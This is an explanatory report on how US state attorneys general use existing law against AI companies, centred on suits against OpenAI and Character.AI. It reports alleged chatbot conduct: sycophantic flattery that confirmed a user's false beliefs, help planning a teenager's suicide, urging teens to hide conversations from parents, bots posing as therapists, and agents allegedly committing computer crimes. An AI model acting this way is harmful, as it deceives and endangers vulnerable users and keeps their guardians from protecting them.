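# How state attorneys general use existing law against AI companies

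## What powers does a state attorney general have over an AI company?

A state attorney general (AG) is the chief legal officer of a US state, who can investigate companies and sue them on behalf of the public. In 2025 and 2026, AGs of both parties used these powers against artificial intelligence (AI) companies, especially chatbot makers. Few of the laws they rely on mention AI. Legislatures and courts developed most of them to address misleading advertisements, dangerous products, careless handling of personal data and misuse of charitable money. Courts have decided very few of the AI cases so far, so much of what is publicly known about them comes from complaints, which present only the state's side.

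Voters elect the attorney general (AG) in 43 states; in the others, the governor, the legislature or the state's highest court chooses the AG. The AG serves as the state government's lawyer and also enforces certain laws on behalf of the public. When enforcing those laws, the AG has no client in the ordinary sense. A parent whose child was harmed may be an important witness, and the AG may ask the court to order refunds or compensation, but the parent cannot direct or settle the case.

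An attorney general's most common tool is the state's UDAP statute, which bans unfair or deceptive acts or practices in trade or commerce. A victim who sues must normally prove a personal injury or loss and trace it to the defendant, but under most UDAP statutes the state can win by proving that a practice was likely to mislead reasonable consumers, without showing that anyone was misled or lost money. Terms of service often send a user's dispute to private arbitration, but the state never accepted those terms and can generally go straight to court.

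A civil penalty is a payment to the state for breaking a statute, usually set per violation and owed even if no victim claims damages. California's unfair competition law allows up to $2,500 per violation, so the maximum total depends on how the court counts violations. If a company shows a misleading safety claim to 100,000 Californians, the maximum is $250 million if the court counts each viewing, or $2,500 if it counts the claim once. Judges have wide discretion over the count, and the two sides fight hard over it.

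An injunction, a court order to do or stop doing something, may matter more to an AI company than a penalty because it can control how the company tests, labels or restricts a product for years. It binds only the company in the case, and a state court will write it to protect that state's residents, but a company that runs one model nationwide may find it simpler to make the change everywhere.

### From warning letter to court order

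Many cases begin with a letter. On December 9, 2025, 42 AGs wrote to the makers of the best-known chatbots, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI (Iowa Attorney General, 2025). They objected to "sycophantic" outputs, which flatter users or validate their doubts and anger to win their approval, and to "delusional" outputs, which are false or likely to mislead, such as a chatbot's claim to be a real person. They cited news reports connecting chatbots with the suicides of two teenagers, a murder-suicide in Connecticut and hospitalizations for psychosis, along with reports of bots with adult personas pursuing romances with children. They partly blamed reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method that uses people's ratings of answers to steer the model, because it can reward agreement over truth.

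In the letter, the AGs listed duties under their states' laws to warn users of risks, avoid marketing defective products, refrain from unfair or deceptive practices and protect children's privacy online. They added that some conversations might break criminal laws, such as those against encouraging suicide, or rules against giving mental health advice without a license. They wrote that they were "concerned that you are violating those laws", wording that does not accuse any one company of a particular violation.

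The AGs then made sixteen demands and asked each company to commit to them by January 16, 2026. The demands included safety tests before release, a working procedure for recalling a dangerous product, warnings permanently visible on the chat screen, and named executives responsible for safety. The AGs also wanted independent audits that regulators could review, and a separation of revenue decisions from model safety decisions. Several of these demands go well beyond what general consumer statutes spell out. To impose them on an unwilling company, an AG would have to win them in court or negotiate them in a settlement.

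A letter of this kind doesn't compel the recipient to do anything, but it does put the recipient on notice, which can count later in states where penalties depend on what a company knew. In July 2026, Taylor, Friedman and Waltz (2026), three lawyers at a firm that defends companies against AGs, wrote in *Compliance in the wild west* that the major AI companies had made no public statement about the letter. They report that xAI also made no public statement after 35 AGs wrote to it in January 2026 about sexual images that its chatbot Grok had produced of people without their consent.

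An AG can then issue a subpoena or a civil investigative demand, which is a legally binding written order to hand over documents, answer questions or testify under oath. The AG usually doesn't need a judge's permission or a pending lawsuit. The company can ask a court to narrow the demand, and the AG can ask a court to enforce it. In AI cases, internal files tend to hold the most important facts, such as what the safety tests found, how many complaints came in and who approved the release. A coalition of states issued such an order to OpenAI on June 12, 2026, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Preemption Talks* (2026). A subpoena is not a finding of wrongdoing, and many investigations end without a lawsuit.

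If the AG sues, the case opens with a complaint, which sets out the alleged facts and the laws the company allegedly broke. Florida's suit against OpenAI and the eight-state suit against the same company both began this way. The defendant will usually ask the judge to dismiss the case. To decide, the judge assumes that the alleged facts are true and considers only whether the law would cover them. If the state survives this motion, the case continues, but the state has not yet proved what the company did. At trial, the state must show that its account is more likely true than not, a much lower bar than in a criminal case.

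Most AG cases against companies settle. The company typically pays, admits no wrongdoing and promises to change specified practices, either in an agreement with the AG or in a consent judgment, which a judge signs and can enforce. Its obligations may last for years and include regular reports to the state and sometimes an outside monitor. If it breaks the terms, it risks further penalties or contempt of court. Settlements set no precedent, so an AG can change one company's behavior without establishing whether the legal theory was sound. AGs seem to accept this limit. Taylor and colleagues report that AGs have openly described enforcement actions and large settlements as the most effective way to regulate AI at this early stage.

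### The laws they use

The table gives the main theories in general terms. Details differ from state to state, and a single complaint often combines several.

| Law | What the state must prove | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|
| UDAP statute: deceptive practice | A statement, omission or practice likely to mislead a consumer who is acting reasonably | Civil penalties, injunction, refunds |
| UDAP statute: unfair practice | Harm that meets the state's test of unfairness, even if the practice misled nobody | Civil penalties, injunction, refunds |
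| Product liability | A design defect (a flaw in the design that makes the product unreasonably dangerous) or a missing warning, and injury that resulted | Damages, sometimes an injunction |
| Public nuisance | An unreasonable interference with a right common to the public, such as health or safety | Abatement: an order to end the nuisance or pay for ending it |
| Privacy statutes | Collection, use or sharing of personal data in a way the statute forbids | Civil penalties, injunction |
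| Child-safety statutes | Breach of a specific duty toward minors who use a service | Civil penalties, injunction |
| Civil rights law | Intentional discrimination or, where the statute allows it, disparate impact (unequal effects on a protected group, without proof of intent) | Injunction, damages, civil penalties |
| Charitable trust authority | Diversion of charitable assets from their stated purpose | Court order blocking, undoing or placing conditions on a transaction |

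Other state bodies can also use their own powers against AI companies. Pennsylvania's Department of State, which oversees professional licensing, has brought an action against the chatbot company Character.AI over bots that allegedly posed as licensed psychiatrists.

### Who does the work

A case against a large AI company takes money, staff and technical knowledge that a single office may lack, so AGs have long joined forces. Their best-known joint effort, against the tobacco industry, ended in 1998 with a settlement covering 46 states and worth more than $200 billion over its first 25 years. In a multistate case, a few offices normally lead and the others contribute their names, their residents' complaints and their bargaining power. Pennsylvania, New Jersey, West Virginia and Massachusetts led the chatbot letter, and the companies were to arrange meetings with Pennsylvania and New Jersey,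 according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General in Letter* (2025). The signers ranged from Alabama and Florida to New York and Washington. Texas and California, where most of the recipients have their offices, did not sign.

States also hire private law firms. Florida's complaint against OpenAI lists one alongside the state's own lawyers. These firms bring experience and staff. They often work for a share of whatever the state recovers, so an AG can take on an expensive case without asking the legislature for money. Defendants object that this gives private lawyers a personal stake in how the state uses its power. California's Supreme Court accepted the practice in a 2010 case over lead paint, provided that government lawyers keep control of the litigation.

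Some AGs also cooperate with the AI industry. North Carolina's Democratic AG and Utah's Republican AG chair a joint AI task force, and Kelley Drye's *State Attorneys General Announce AI Task Force* names OpenAI and Microsoft as partners. Both companies also received the chatbot letter. According to the Utah Attorney General, one of the group's aims is to develop basic safeguards for AI developers, especially to protect children. These safeguards would be voluntary, but an AG could later cite them in court as evidence of what a careful company does.

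New York has gone furthest toward a standing team. On November 17, 2026, its AG, Letitia James, announced the AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement and Transparency Unit (ASSET) within the office's Economic Justice Division. According to StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026), the unit will be led by Cristy Phillips, previously special counsel in that division, and will lead enforcement of the RAISE Act, New York's new statute on advanced AI models, from January 1, 2027. It will also help enforce state laws on chatbots and suicidal users, on chatbot features that may harm children, and on intimate images made with AI. Most of these laws are new and specific to AI, but the unit will also lend technical expertise to investigations across the office, which could strengthen cases under older statutes.

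### Can the federal government stop them?

Valid federal law overrides conflicting state law, a rule known as preemption. Congress can preempt state law expressly, or a court can find that a state law and a federal one cannot operate together. A federal agency can preempt state law only within the authority Congress has given it, and a president has no general power to cancel state laws by order. The effect of a federal measure on AGs depends largely on which state laws it covers. A measure preempting only AI-specific statutes would prevent New York's AG from enforcing the RAISE Act but not the state's consumer protection law.

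As of early December 2026, Congress had not preempted state AI laws. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. By that November, Republicans were trying again (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). The National Association of Attorneys General (NAAG) answered with a letter on behalf of 36 AGs from both parties, who argued that broad preemption would keep states from responding quickly to new risks. These proposals targeted laws about AI, but they might also have blocked a consumer protection suit over a chatbot, depending on the exceptions in the final text.

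President Trump then acted alone, signing Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025, published as the White House's *ENSURING A NATIONAL POLICY FRAMEWORK FOR ARTIFICIAL INTELLIGENCE* (2025). He directed the US Attorney General to form a task force that would challenge "State AI laws" in court. He told the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" ones and withhold certain broadband funds from states that have them. He also directed two federal agencies to work on grounds for preemption. The order's text does not ban enforcement of state AI laws, although StateScoop has described it that way. It also does not name consumer protection law as a target. It leaves "State AI laws" undefined, but an unfair-practices statute from the 1970s would be an odd fit for the term.

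Trump's order could reach further through its instruction to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, to explain when federal law against deception overrides state laws that require AI models to alter truthful outputs. The FTC's proposed statement, released for comment on July 1, 2026, treated a law like Colorado's AI Act, a statute on algorithmic discrimination, as preempted wherever it conflicts with a federal scheme. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law at all. If the FTC's theory did hold, a company might also try it against an injunction under a general civil rights law, since the supposed conflict comes from what the state orders, not which statute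 it uses. No court has ruled on the theory. Colorado replaced its act in May 2026, before any decision in the suits xAI and the Justice Department had brought against it.

The bills in Congress are narrower. A discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, released in June 2026, would have barred states for three years from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, as quoted in The Daily Signal's *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations*. It would have left in place state laws on what happens once a model is in use and, on a plain reading, general consumer protection law, which does not specifically regulate AI development. The office of Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, gave a California law on disclosing training data as an example of a law the draft would block, according to Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls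 facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. More than 200 state legislators, almost evenly split between the parties, still asked Congress to remove the preemption, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026).

Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced a successor, the FRONTIER Act, on July 23, 2026. It would require the largest developers to manage catastrophic risks, undergo independent audits and report incidents. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows no action beyond referral to two House committees. According to Broadband Breakfast, the bill would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting, but its savings clauses, which list the laws a bill leaves alone, protect generally applicable law and protections for minors. These clauses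 should protect UDAP suits. A developer sued for hiding a known danger could still argue that the state was inventing a new duty of risk transparency. The AG would answer that the duty not to deceive customers is an old one that applies to every business.

The bill will expire unless Congress passes it before the current term ends in early January 2027. Democrats take over the House then, and Trahan has already called for "floor preemption", under which a federal law would override weaker state rules but leave more protective ones in force.

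## When is a harmful chatbot an unfair practice or a defective product?

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on June 1, 2026, over harm that ChatGPT allegedly caused to its users and to people whom users attacked. Rinkerman (2026) describes it as the first state-led suit against the company. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) contains ten counts. Four fall under the Florida Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act, the state's UDAP statute, and cover unfair, unconscionable and deceptive conduct and the collection of children's data. Five rest on common law, the rules judges developed case by case: negligence, gross negligence, design defect, failure to warn and fraud. The last alleges a public nuisance. All ten rely on largely the same facts, but what Florida must prove differs considerably between counts.

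OpenAI first moved the suit to federal court, arguing that Florida's references to a federal children's privacy law raised a federal question. Florida replied that it was suing only under state law and asked for its legal costs, according to WQCS's *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* (2026). In September the federal court sent the case back for lack of jurisdiction, according to Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026). On September 28, Attorney General James Uthmeier asked the state court for a temporary injunction. The injunction would require OpenAI to keep minors in Florida off ChatGPT, stop misrepresenting the chatbot's safety, and stop it from prolonging conversations to hold users' attention, according to Stan's *Stop calling it safe* (2026). As of early December, no ruling on that request was publicly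 known, nor was any motion by OpenAI to dismiss Florida's case. OpenAI's legal arguments on the main issues are known from private lawsuits.

### Deception: what OpenAI told its users

Florida uses the usual definition of a deceptive practice but adds that the practice must be to the consumer's detriment. The state tries to meet this definition by comparing OpenAI's marketing with the product's alleged behavior.

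| What OpenAI told or showed the public | What Florida alleges |
|---|---|
| A LinkedIn post: ChatGPT "helps keep teens safe by default" | Researchers posing as teenagers obtained plans for drug use, extreme diets and self-injury. Adam Raine, 16, died by suicide after ChatGPT helped him plan it. The free version checks nobody's age. |
| A web page: safety is "core to our mission" | OpenAI gave its GPT-4o model one week of safety evaluation instead of months. It promised a safety team 20% of its computing power and delivered 1–2%. |
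| Advertisements in which ChatGPT helps to run a 2,000-acre farm and a tamale business; posts about managing one's health; Altman's talk of "Ph.D. level experts" | AI assistants made errors in about 45% of answers about news in an international study. ChatGPT gave wrong tax advice and invented court cases that lawyers then cited. |
| ChatGPT's use of "I" and of emotional language | ChatGPT is software that imitates what a person would say, and it has no feelings. |

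The claim about teenagers looks the easiest to prove false, because it describes how the product behaves with its ordinary settings, which anyone can test. The line about OpenAI's mission is more doubtful because courts excuse "puffery", praise so vague or exaggerated that no reasonable buyer would rely on it. OpenAI could also call "a pocketful of experts" puffery. Florida tries to get around this by alleging that OpenAI also represented its safety testing as adequate. That allegation is more specific, but the state will have to show which statements gave ordinary users that impression. The broken computing pledge may show the company's priorities, though it probably influenced few people's choice of chatbot.

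Some of the evidence on reliability only loosely supports the claim. The 45% figure covers several companies' assistants. Florida also cites a medical study in which people who used AI misdiagnosed conditions as often as people working alone. This undercuts advertising that presents ChatGPT as a health adviser, but it doesn't show that the AI made anyone's diagnosis worse. Florida also objects that the advertisements never mention errors. OpenAI can point to the notice under ChatGPT's text box that it can make mistakes, but courts judge the overall impression, so a small notice may not be enough to correct a bold claim.

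Fraud, which Florida alleges against OpenAI but not Altman, is harder to prove. It normally requires a statement the speaker knew was false and a consumer who relied on it and suffered harm. The Florida Attorney General alleges that OpenAI "has known, or should have known" that ChatGPT was unsafe for teenagers. "Should have known" describes carelessness, which is enough for a civil penalty under Florida's UDAP statute but usually not for fraud.

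### Unfairness: two tests and a penalty

Florida's courts have used two tests of unfairness, and the state pleads both. The older test, which Florida's Supreme Court quoted in 2003, treats a practice as unfair if it offends established public policy and is immoral, unethical, oppressive, unscrupulous or substantially injurious to consumers. This gives judges a lot of discretion. Florida lists ten practices, including offering ChatGPT without age checks, building in features that encourage compulsive use, and releasing it without adequate safety tests.

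A Florida appeals court applied the newer test in 2014. Under that test, a practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably have avoided and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. The FTC adopted the test in 1980, after critics accused the agency of using the older one to ban whatever it disliked, and Congress wrote the newer test into federal law in 1994. Under the federal version, an offense against public policy can support a finding of unfairness but cannot be the main reason for it.

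Florida's allegations about sycophancy show how the newer test could work. ChatGPT allegedly assured a user named Allan Brooks for weeks that his musings about mathematics had broken modern cryptography, and told him he needed a paid subscription to develop them. A former OpenAI safety researcher who examined the logs found that ChatGPT agreed with Brooks in 86% of its messages and flattered him in 91%. Flattering users about falsehoods has little apparent benefit, even if they enjoy an agreeable tone, and OpenAI itself has conceded that a version of GPT-4o was "overly supportive but disingenuous". Brooks also tried to protect himself by repeatedly asking whether the theory was real, but ChatGPT told him it was.

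Brooks is Canadian, however, and Florida will need evidence of injury to Floridians. The state also claims more than it needs to when it alleges that ChatGPT's dangers outweigh any benefit of using it. A judge is unlikely to accept that about a product so many people use for ordinary work. Florida would do better to argue that one feature, or the lack of one safeguard, does more harm than good.

The choice of test is part of a wider dispute over state power. TechFreedom, a technology policy group, wants states to apply their unfair competition laws in line with modern readings of the federal statute. On consumer protection, it wants Congress to preempt state law as applied to AI services and let AGs enforce federal law in federal court. It agrees that consumer law should treat AI like any other technology, but says inconsistent state rules would stifle AI services and encourage abusive litigation.

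The Electronic Privacy Information Center took the opposing view in *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) that no law has an exemption for AI. TechFreedom's plan would create something close to one, since state consumer law would still apply to a car dealer but not to a chatbot company. States could also lose their penalties, because the FTC Act generally provides none for a first unfair or deceptive practice. TechFreedom's argument is stronger on unfairness than on deception. States define deception much as the FTC does, but the older unfairness test could let two judges reach opposite results on identical facts. Florida's statute already goes partway toward TechFreedom's plan by requiring courts to give great weight to the FTC's interpretations.

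Florida also calls OpenAI's conduct unconscionable, but this count seems weaker than those for deception and unfairness. The contract cases the state relies on require that the weaker party had no meaningful choice and that the terms unreasonably favor the other side. ChatGPT's terms of use are take-it-or-leave-it. But to show one-sidedness, Florida points to misleading safety claims and missing safeguards, which are not contract terms.

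The maximum civil penalty is $10,000 for each willful violation, including those where the company should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive. Suppose, using invented figures, that OpenAI ran 50 misleading advertisements in Florida and that they affected 200,000 users. The state could collect at most $500,000 if each advertisement counts as one violation, but up to $2 billion if each affected user does. OpenAI could pay the smaller sum without changing anything, so how the court counts violations may affect a settlement more than any other ruling on penalties.

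### Negligence, defects and warnings

To prove negligence, Florida must show that OpenAI owed a duty of care, breached it and caused harm by doing so. The state alleges that OpenAI designed an unsafe product, tested it too little and failed to warn of its risks. Gross negligence requires a conscious disregard for people's safety and can lead to punitive damages. For this claim, the state relies mainly on the 2024 launch of GPT-4o. It alleges that OpenAI moved the launch date to one day before a Google release and that Altman overruled employees who wanted more time for testing.

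For the design-defect count, the state doesn't have to prove carelessness. Product law makes a manufacturer strictly liable for a defective product, meaning that it must pay for the injuries even if it took reasonable care. Florida argues for a defect in three ways:

- **Consumer expectations.** Ordinary users would not expect a chatbot to volunteer suggestions about self-harm or violence, or to cause addiction in teenagers.
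- **Risk against benefit.** The state weighs deaths, addiction and cognitive decline against the usefulness of a chatbot. It even counts human extinction among the risks, because Altman has spoken of it.
- **A safer alternative design.** OpenAI could have built a chatbot without the harmful features.

The third argument is weak as pleaded. Florida doesn't describe an alternative in any technical detail, and one of its suggestions, that OpenAI should have listened to its own scientists, concerns management more than design. That may not defeat the claim, since Florida's Supreme Court held in 2015 that a plaintiff need not prove a safer design. OpenAI's later changes, such as the parental controls it added in September 2025, could also help the state show that safer designs were feasible, though Florida considers those controls inadequate.

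On the failure-to-warn count, Florida must show that OpenAI knew or should have known about a danger and did not adequately disclose it. Florida says OpenAI never told users that ChatGPT might suggest self-harm or violence, or might foster addiction. A general notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes would not cover those risks. But OpenAI could dispute whether a clearer warning would have changed what a teenager in crisis did.

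Causation may be the hardest part of all these counts. In 2025 a student killed two people and injured six at Florida State University. ChatGPT had allegedly told him when the student union was busiest and, minutes before the attack, how to operate his gun. Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reports that OpenAI responded to three private suits over the shooting by arguing that chatbots aren't liable for the criminal use of factual information. Courts have long been reluctant to hold a supplier responsible for someone else's crime, and many treat a suicide as the person's own act, which breaks the chain of causation.

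Florida replies that the harm was foreseeable. In 2023 OpenAI published a warning that GPT-4 might give advice on committing crimes if prompted with unsafe input. The state's argument is stronger where ChatGPT allegedly encouraged the act, as in Raine's case, than where it supplied facts also found in a gun manual. Under the deception count, Florida can seek a penalty without proving that ChatGPT caused anyone's death.

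Another difficulty is that a negligence or product claim normally belongs to the injured person. Florida asserts that its attorney general may bring such claims whenever the public interest requires, and it seeks damages for the state and its citizens. OpenAI could object that the families already have their own lawsuits.

Even if OpenAI broke the law, Altman would not be personally liable just for running the company. He may be liable if he took part in the violation himself or, under many consumer statutes, if he knew of it and could have stopped it. The Florida Attorney General devotes many pages to accusations of dishonesty from Altman's former colleagues, some about companies he ran before OpenAI. These accusations may damage his credibility without connecting him to anything a Floridian saw or used. The allegation that he personally cut short GPT-4o's safety testing is much more relevant,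 but Florida will need documents or testimony to support it.

### Product or speech?

Strict liability covers products, and courts have usually declined to extend it to services or ideas. In 1991 a federal appeals court refused to hold a publisher strictly liable after two readers relied on its mushroom guide and needed liver transplants, because the information in the book was not a product. A chatbot's bad medical advice resembles the information in that guide. Strict liability seems to fit a missing age check better, since it is more like a missing guard on a machine.

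Judge Anne Conway made a similar distinction in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal case in Orlando. Megan Garcia sued after her 14-year-old son became attached to a Character.AI chatbot and killed himself. According to Quimbee's case summary, the company argued that the chatbot's output was protected speech or, alternatively, that its app was a service, not a product. In May 2025 Conway ruled that the app was a product where the claims arose from defects in the app rather than ideas or expressions within it. She dismissed a claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress. Futurism reported that she let the product claims continue against the company, its two founders and Google.

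If Florida's state court follows her, the complaints about age checks and parental controls should count as product claims. Sycophancy is harder to classify, because it is a design choice that appears only in what the chatbot says. OpenAI has argued in the shooting cases that ChatGPT isn't a product.

Conway wrote that she was "not prepared" to hold that Character.AI's outputs were speech "at this stage", and she allowed the company to assert its users' right to receive them, according to the news report carried by MTSU. *Judge* (2025), by the legal news service Mealey's, overstated this as a ruling that the outputs were not protected speech. Critics thought she had avoided the question. FIRE, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, called her analysis cursory. A writer for AEI found ample precedent for the company's free speech argument, since courts have repeatedly dismissed negligence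 and product claims over harmful speech, including speech blamed for a minor's suicide.

The parties later settled, so no appeals court reviewed the decision. It doesn't bind the state judge in Florida's case. The issue has come up again in the Florida State suits, where a victim's widow has told the federal court that the First Amendment cannot shield OpenAI's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

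The First Amendment doesn't protect misleading advertising, so it poses little threat to Florida's deception claims about OpenAI's marketing. The requested injunction is more vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge. Stan reports that it targets ChatGPT's human-like manner, including its use of the first person, and an order about which pronouns a program may use directly regulates wording.

The other usual defense for internet companies is Section 230, a 1996 federal law that bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information someone else provided. It overrides inconsistent state law, so it can defeat an AG's suit as well as a private one. It protects a social network from most claims over its users' posts. But ChatGPT composes its own answers, and Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote the law, have said that it doesn't cover such text. OpenAI could reply that the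 answers derive from other people's writing and the user's prompts. Character.AI did not rely on Section 230 when it asked Conway to dismiss *Garcia*.

### Eight more states and the Meta model

On October 14, 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) found that the suits share lawyers and long identical passages. Their main charge, like Florida's, is that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe and reliable when it was neither. They also describe similar harms, including dangerous medical advice, encouragement of delusions, help with violence and suicide, poor tax advice and damage to critical thinking.

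The states object to the age ratings of 12+ and 13+ that OpenAI claimed for its app. A rating is a concrete statement that parents rely on, so it would be hard to dismiss as puffery. The states also allege that some of ChatGPT's safeguards are easy to get around. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports that Arizona says ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from telling parents, friends or the authorities. If the chat logs confirm this, they would support an unfairness claim, because parents cannot easily prevent a harm that the chatbot helps to hide from them. The suits also raise a different kind of risk from autonomous agents that allegedly committed computer crimes.

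OpenAI replied that ChatGPT is meant for people 13 and over, that users under 18 need a parent's permission, and that the version for teenagers limits material on self-harm, violence and eating disorders. Florida responds that an age rule does little if nobody checks users' ages.

The states are following the model of their campaign against Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. As in the AI cases, AGs used general consumer protection laws to argue that the company had called its product safe for young people while designing it to keep them hooked. In August 2026, Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement that ended a trial over teenage social media addiction and resolved claims by nearly every state. It also agreed to add stronger child-safety measures. The measures bind only Meta, and Levy reports that the company then urged its competitors to adopt similar ones. OpenAI also says it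 wants policies for the whole industry, "not just one company".

The settlement shows that AGs can get money and design changes from a very large company without a new statute. Like other settlements, it left their legal theory untested. The comparison with OpenAI is also imperfect. Section 230 was a bigger obstacle against Meta because users write most of what appears on its platforms. In 2024 a federal judge held that Section 230 barred some of the states' claims about Meta's design features but let much of their case proceed. Addiction may be harder to prove against OpenAI. The company says teenagers spend under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average and that nearly nine in ten of those who use it do so for learning, information, skills or productivity. But that average could include a small group of very heavy users, and the worst alleged harms come from long, intense conversations. The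 states will need OpenAI's usage records to find out how many teenagers have such conversations.

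## What do privacy, child-safety, civil rights and charity laws add?

Privacy, child-safety, civil rights and charity laws let a state win a case without showing that a company misled anyone. A company can break them by collecting a child's data without a parent's consent, rejecting too many loan applicants of one race, or turning charitable assets to private profit. Deception and product claims, by contrast, depend on what a company told its customers or how its product hurt them. AGs have used these four kinds of law against AI companies less often than UDAP statutes, but two of the cases have ended in detailed, binding terms.

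### Kentucky's privacy claims

On January 8, 2026, Kentucky's attorney general, Russell Coleman, sued Character Technologies, whose app Character.AI lets users talk to chatbots that play fictional or real people. *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026), by lawyers at O'Melveny for Bloomberg Government, calls it the first state action against an AI chatbot. Much of it resembles Florida's later suit against OpenAI. Kentucky alleges that the company presented the app as safe for minors while its chatbots drew them into sexual role-play and posed as therapists. One girl allegedly mentioned suicide more than 50 times, and the app neither alerted her parents nor directed her to help.

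Kentucky also alleges that the company reused data it already held to train its language model and hid how it collected and used children's data, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *Kentucky Attorney General Files Lawsuit Against Character AI*. In a second claim, under the Kentucky Consumer Data Protection Act, the state alleges that the company lacked age checks and parental consent. An honest privacy policy would be a good defense to a charge of deception, but the company would still need parental consent.

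Only the AG can enforce the data protection act, so a parent cannot sue under it. The act took effect on January 1, 2026, a week before Coleman sued, and Character.AI had announced the previous October that it would stop minors from having open-ended chats. Most of the conduct Kentucky describes therefore came before the act applied. The act also requires the AG to give a company 30 days' written notice and a chance to fix a violation, which may give Character.AI another defense. The company told the Kentucky Lantern that it had gone further than the law requires to protect minors and had been talking to Coleman's office for months. As of early December, no ruling on Kentucky's claims was publicly known.

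### How Florida borrows a federal law

The main federal law on children's data is the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 (COPPA). It covers online services directed to children under 13, and any other online service whose operator actually knows it is collecting personal information from a child under 13. Operators must tell parents what they collect, get verifiable parental consent before collecting it, and let parents review the data and stop its use.

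Congress allowed state AGs to enforce COPPA themselves, but only in federal court and without civil penalties. Florida avoids both restrictions in count IV of its complaint against OpenAI. It alleges that OpenAI breaks COPPA by collecting data from children under 13 without notifying parents or getting their consent. It relies on a provision of its own UDAP statute, under which a company that violates any law against unfair or deceptive practices also violates the state statute. Florida argues that COPPA is such a law. If the court agrees, the state can seek civil penalties, and proving the COPPA violation would largely prove unfairness. The Florida Attorney General expressly disclaims any claim under COPPA itself, which gave the state an argument against OpenAI's attempt to move the case to federal court.

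ChatGPT serves the general public, so Florida must prove that OpenAI had actual knowledge that users were children, which will be difficult. The state alleges that tens of thousands of Floridians under 13 use ChatGPT, and that OpenAI knows such children use it and can register with a false date of birth. But knowing that some users lie about their age may not count as knowing that a particular user is a child. Florida also complains that OpenAI collects data from people who chat without an account. That may be bad practice, but a company that never asks for a user's age is less likely to actually know it. Internal records could help the state if, for instance, they show that OpenAI's software flagged accounts as probably belonging to young children.

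OpenAI could also argue that COPPA preempts the claim, because the act bars states from imposing liability inconsistent with it. A federal appeals court on the West Coast rejected that argument in a 2022 case against Google, holding that states may add their own remedies for conduct COPPA forbids. That decision doesn't bind a Florida court.

Even a complete victory on count IV would leave most of the alleged harm unaddressed. COPPA protects only children under 13, and Adam Raine was 16. The law also does not regulate what a chatbot may tell a child whose parents have consented.

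### Statutes written for chatbots

Some legislatures have tried to fill that gap with laws about chatbot conversations. New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, requires operators to have a procedure for detecting and responding to suicidal thoughts, and to remind users regularly that they are not talking to a human. The AG can seek up to $15,000 a day. California's companion-chatbot law, in force since January 2026, has similar rules and adds protections for users the operator knows are minors. It lets injured users sue, and the AG can probably enforce it through the state's unfair competition law, which covers any unlawful business practice. Utah restricts how the makers of mental health chatbots may use and sell what users tell them.

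These statutes make an AG's case simpler. If an operator had no procedure for responding to suicidal users, New York doesn't have to show that its chatbot was defective or caused a death. But an operator with an adequate procedure on paper may comply even if its chatbot is harmful in other ways.

Child-safety laws also face First Amendment challenges when they regulate content. California's Age-Appropriate Design Code Act, which the state's AG enforces, would have required online businesses to assess and reduce the risk of children seeing harmful material. In August 2024 a federal appeals court upheld an order blocking that requirement, reasoning that the requirement pressed companies to judge and censor speech for the state. A trial judge blocked the whole act in March 2025, and California appealed. A rule that a chatbot must identify itself as software seems more likely to survive a First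 Amendment challenge than a rule about which subjects it may discuss with teenagers.

### When the company runs out of money

Character Technologies, which was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on October 12, 2026. Bankruptcy halts most private lawsuits against a company, but a state may generally continue a case that enforces its consumer or privacy laws. Kentucky can still ask its court for an injunction and a penalty, but it has to compete with the company's other creditors to collect the money. Kentucky also sued the founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, whom the company's bankruptcy does not normally protect. Those claims may now be worth more than the claims against the company, if the state can prove that the two men took part in the violations.

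Character.AI is selling its business, and an injunction may not bind the buyer, which was not a party to the case. Forty AGs raised this problem on October 14 in a notice to the bankruptcy court. According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), a multistate investigation had found potential consumer protection and privacy violations. The AGs said that Character.AI had limited minors' access voluntarily, so a new owner could reverse the limits.

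The states set nine conditions for anyone acquiring the platform and its data. Judge Brendan Shannon approved the bidding rules on November 4 after indicating that he would overrule the states' objections. The next day the company filed a model sale contract that included none of the nine conditions, as Rijo (2026) found in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*. Under the contract, AG investigations also do not count as a serious problem with the business. Rijo notes that the judge could still add protections when approving the sale.

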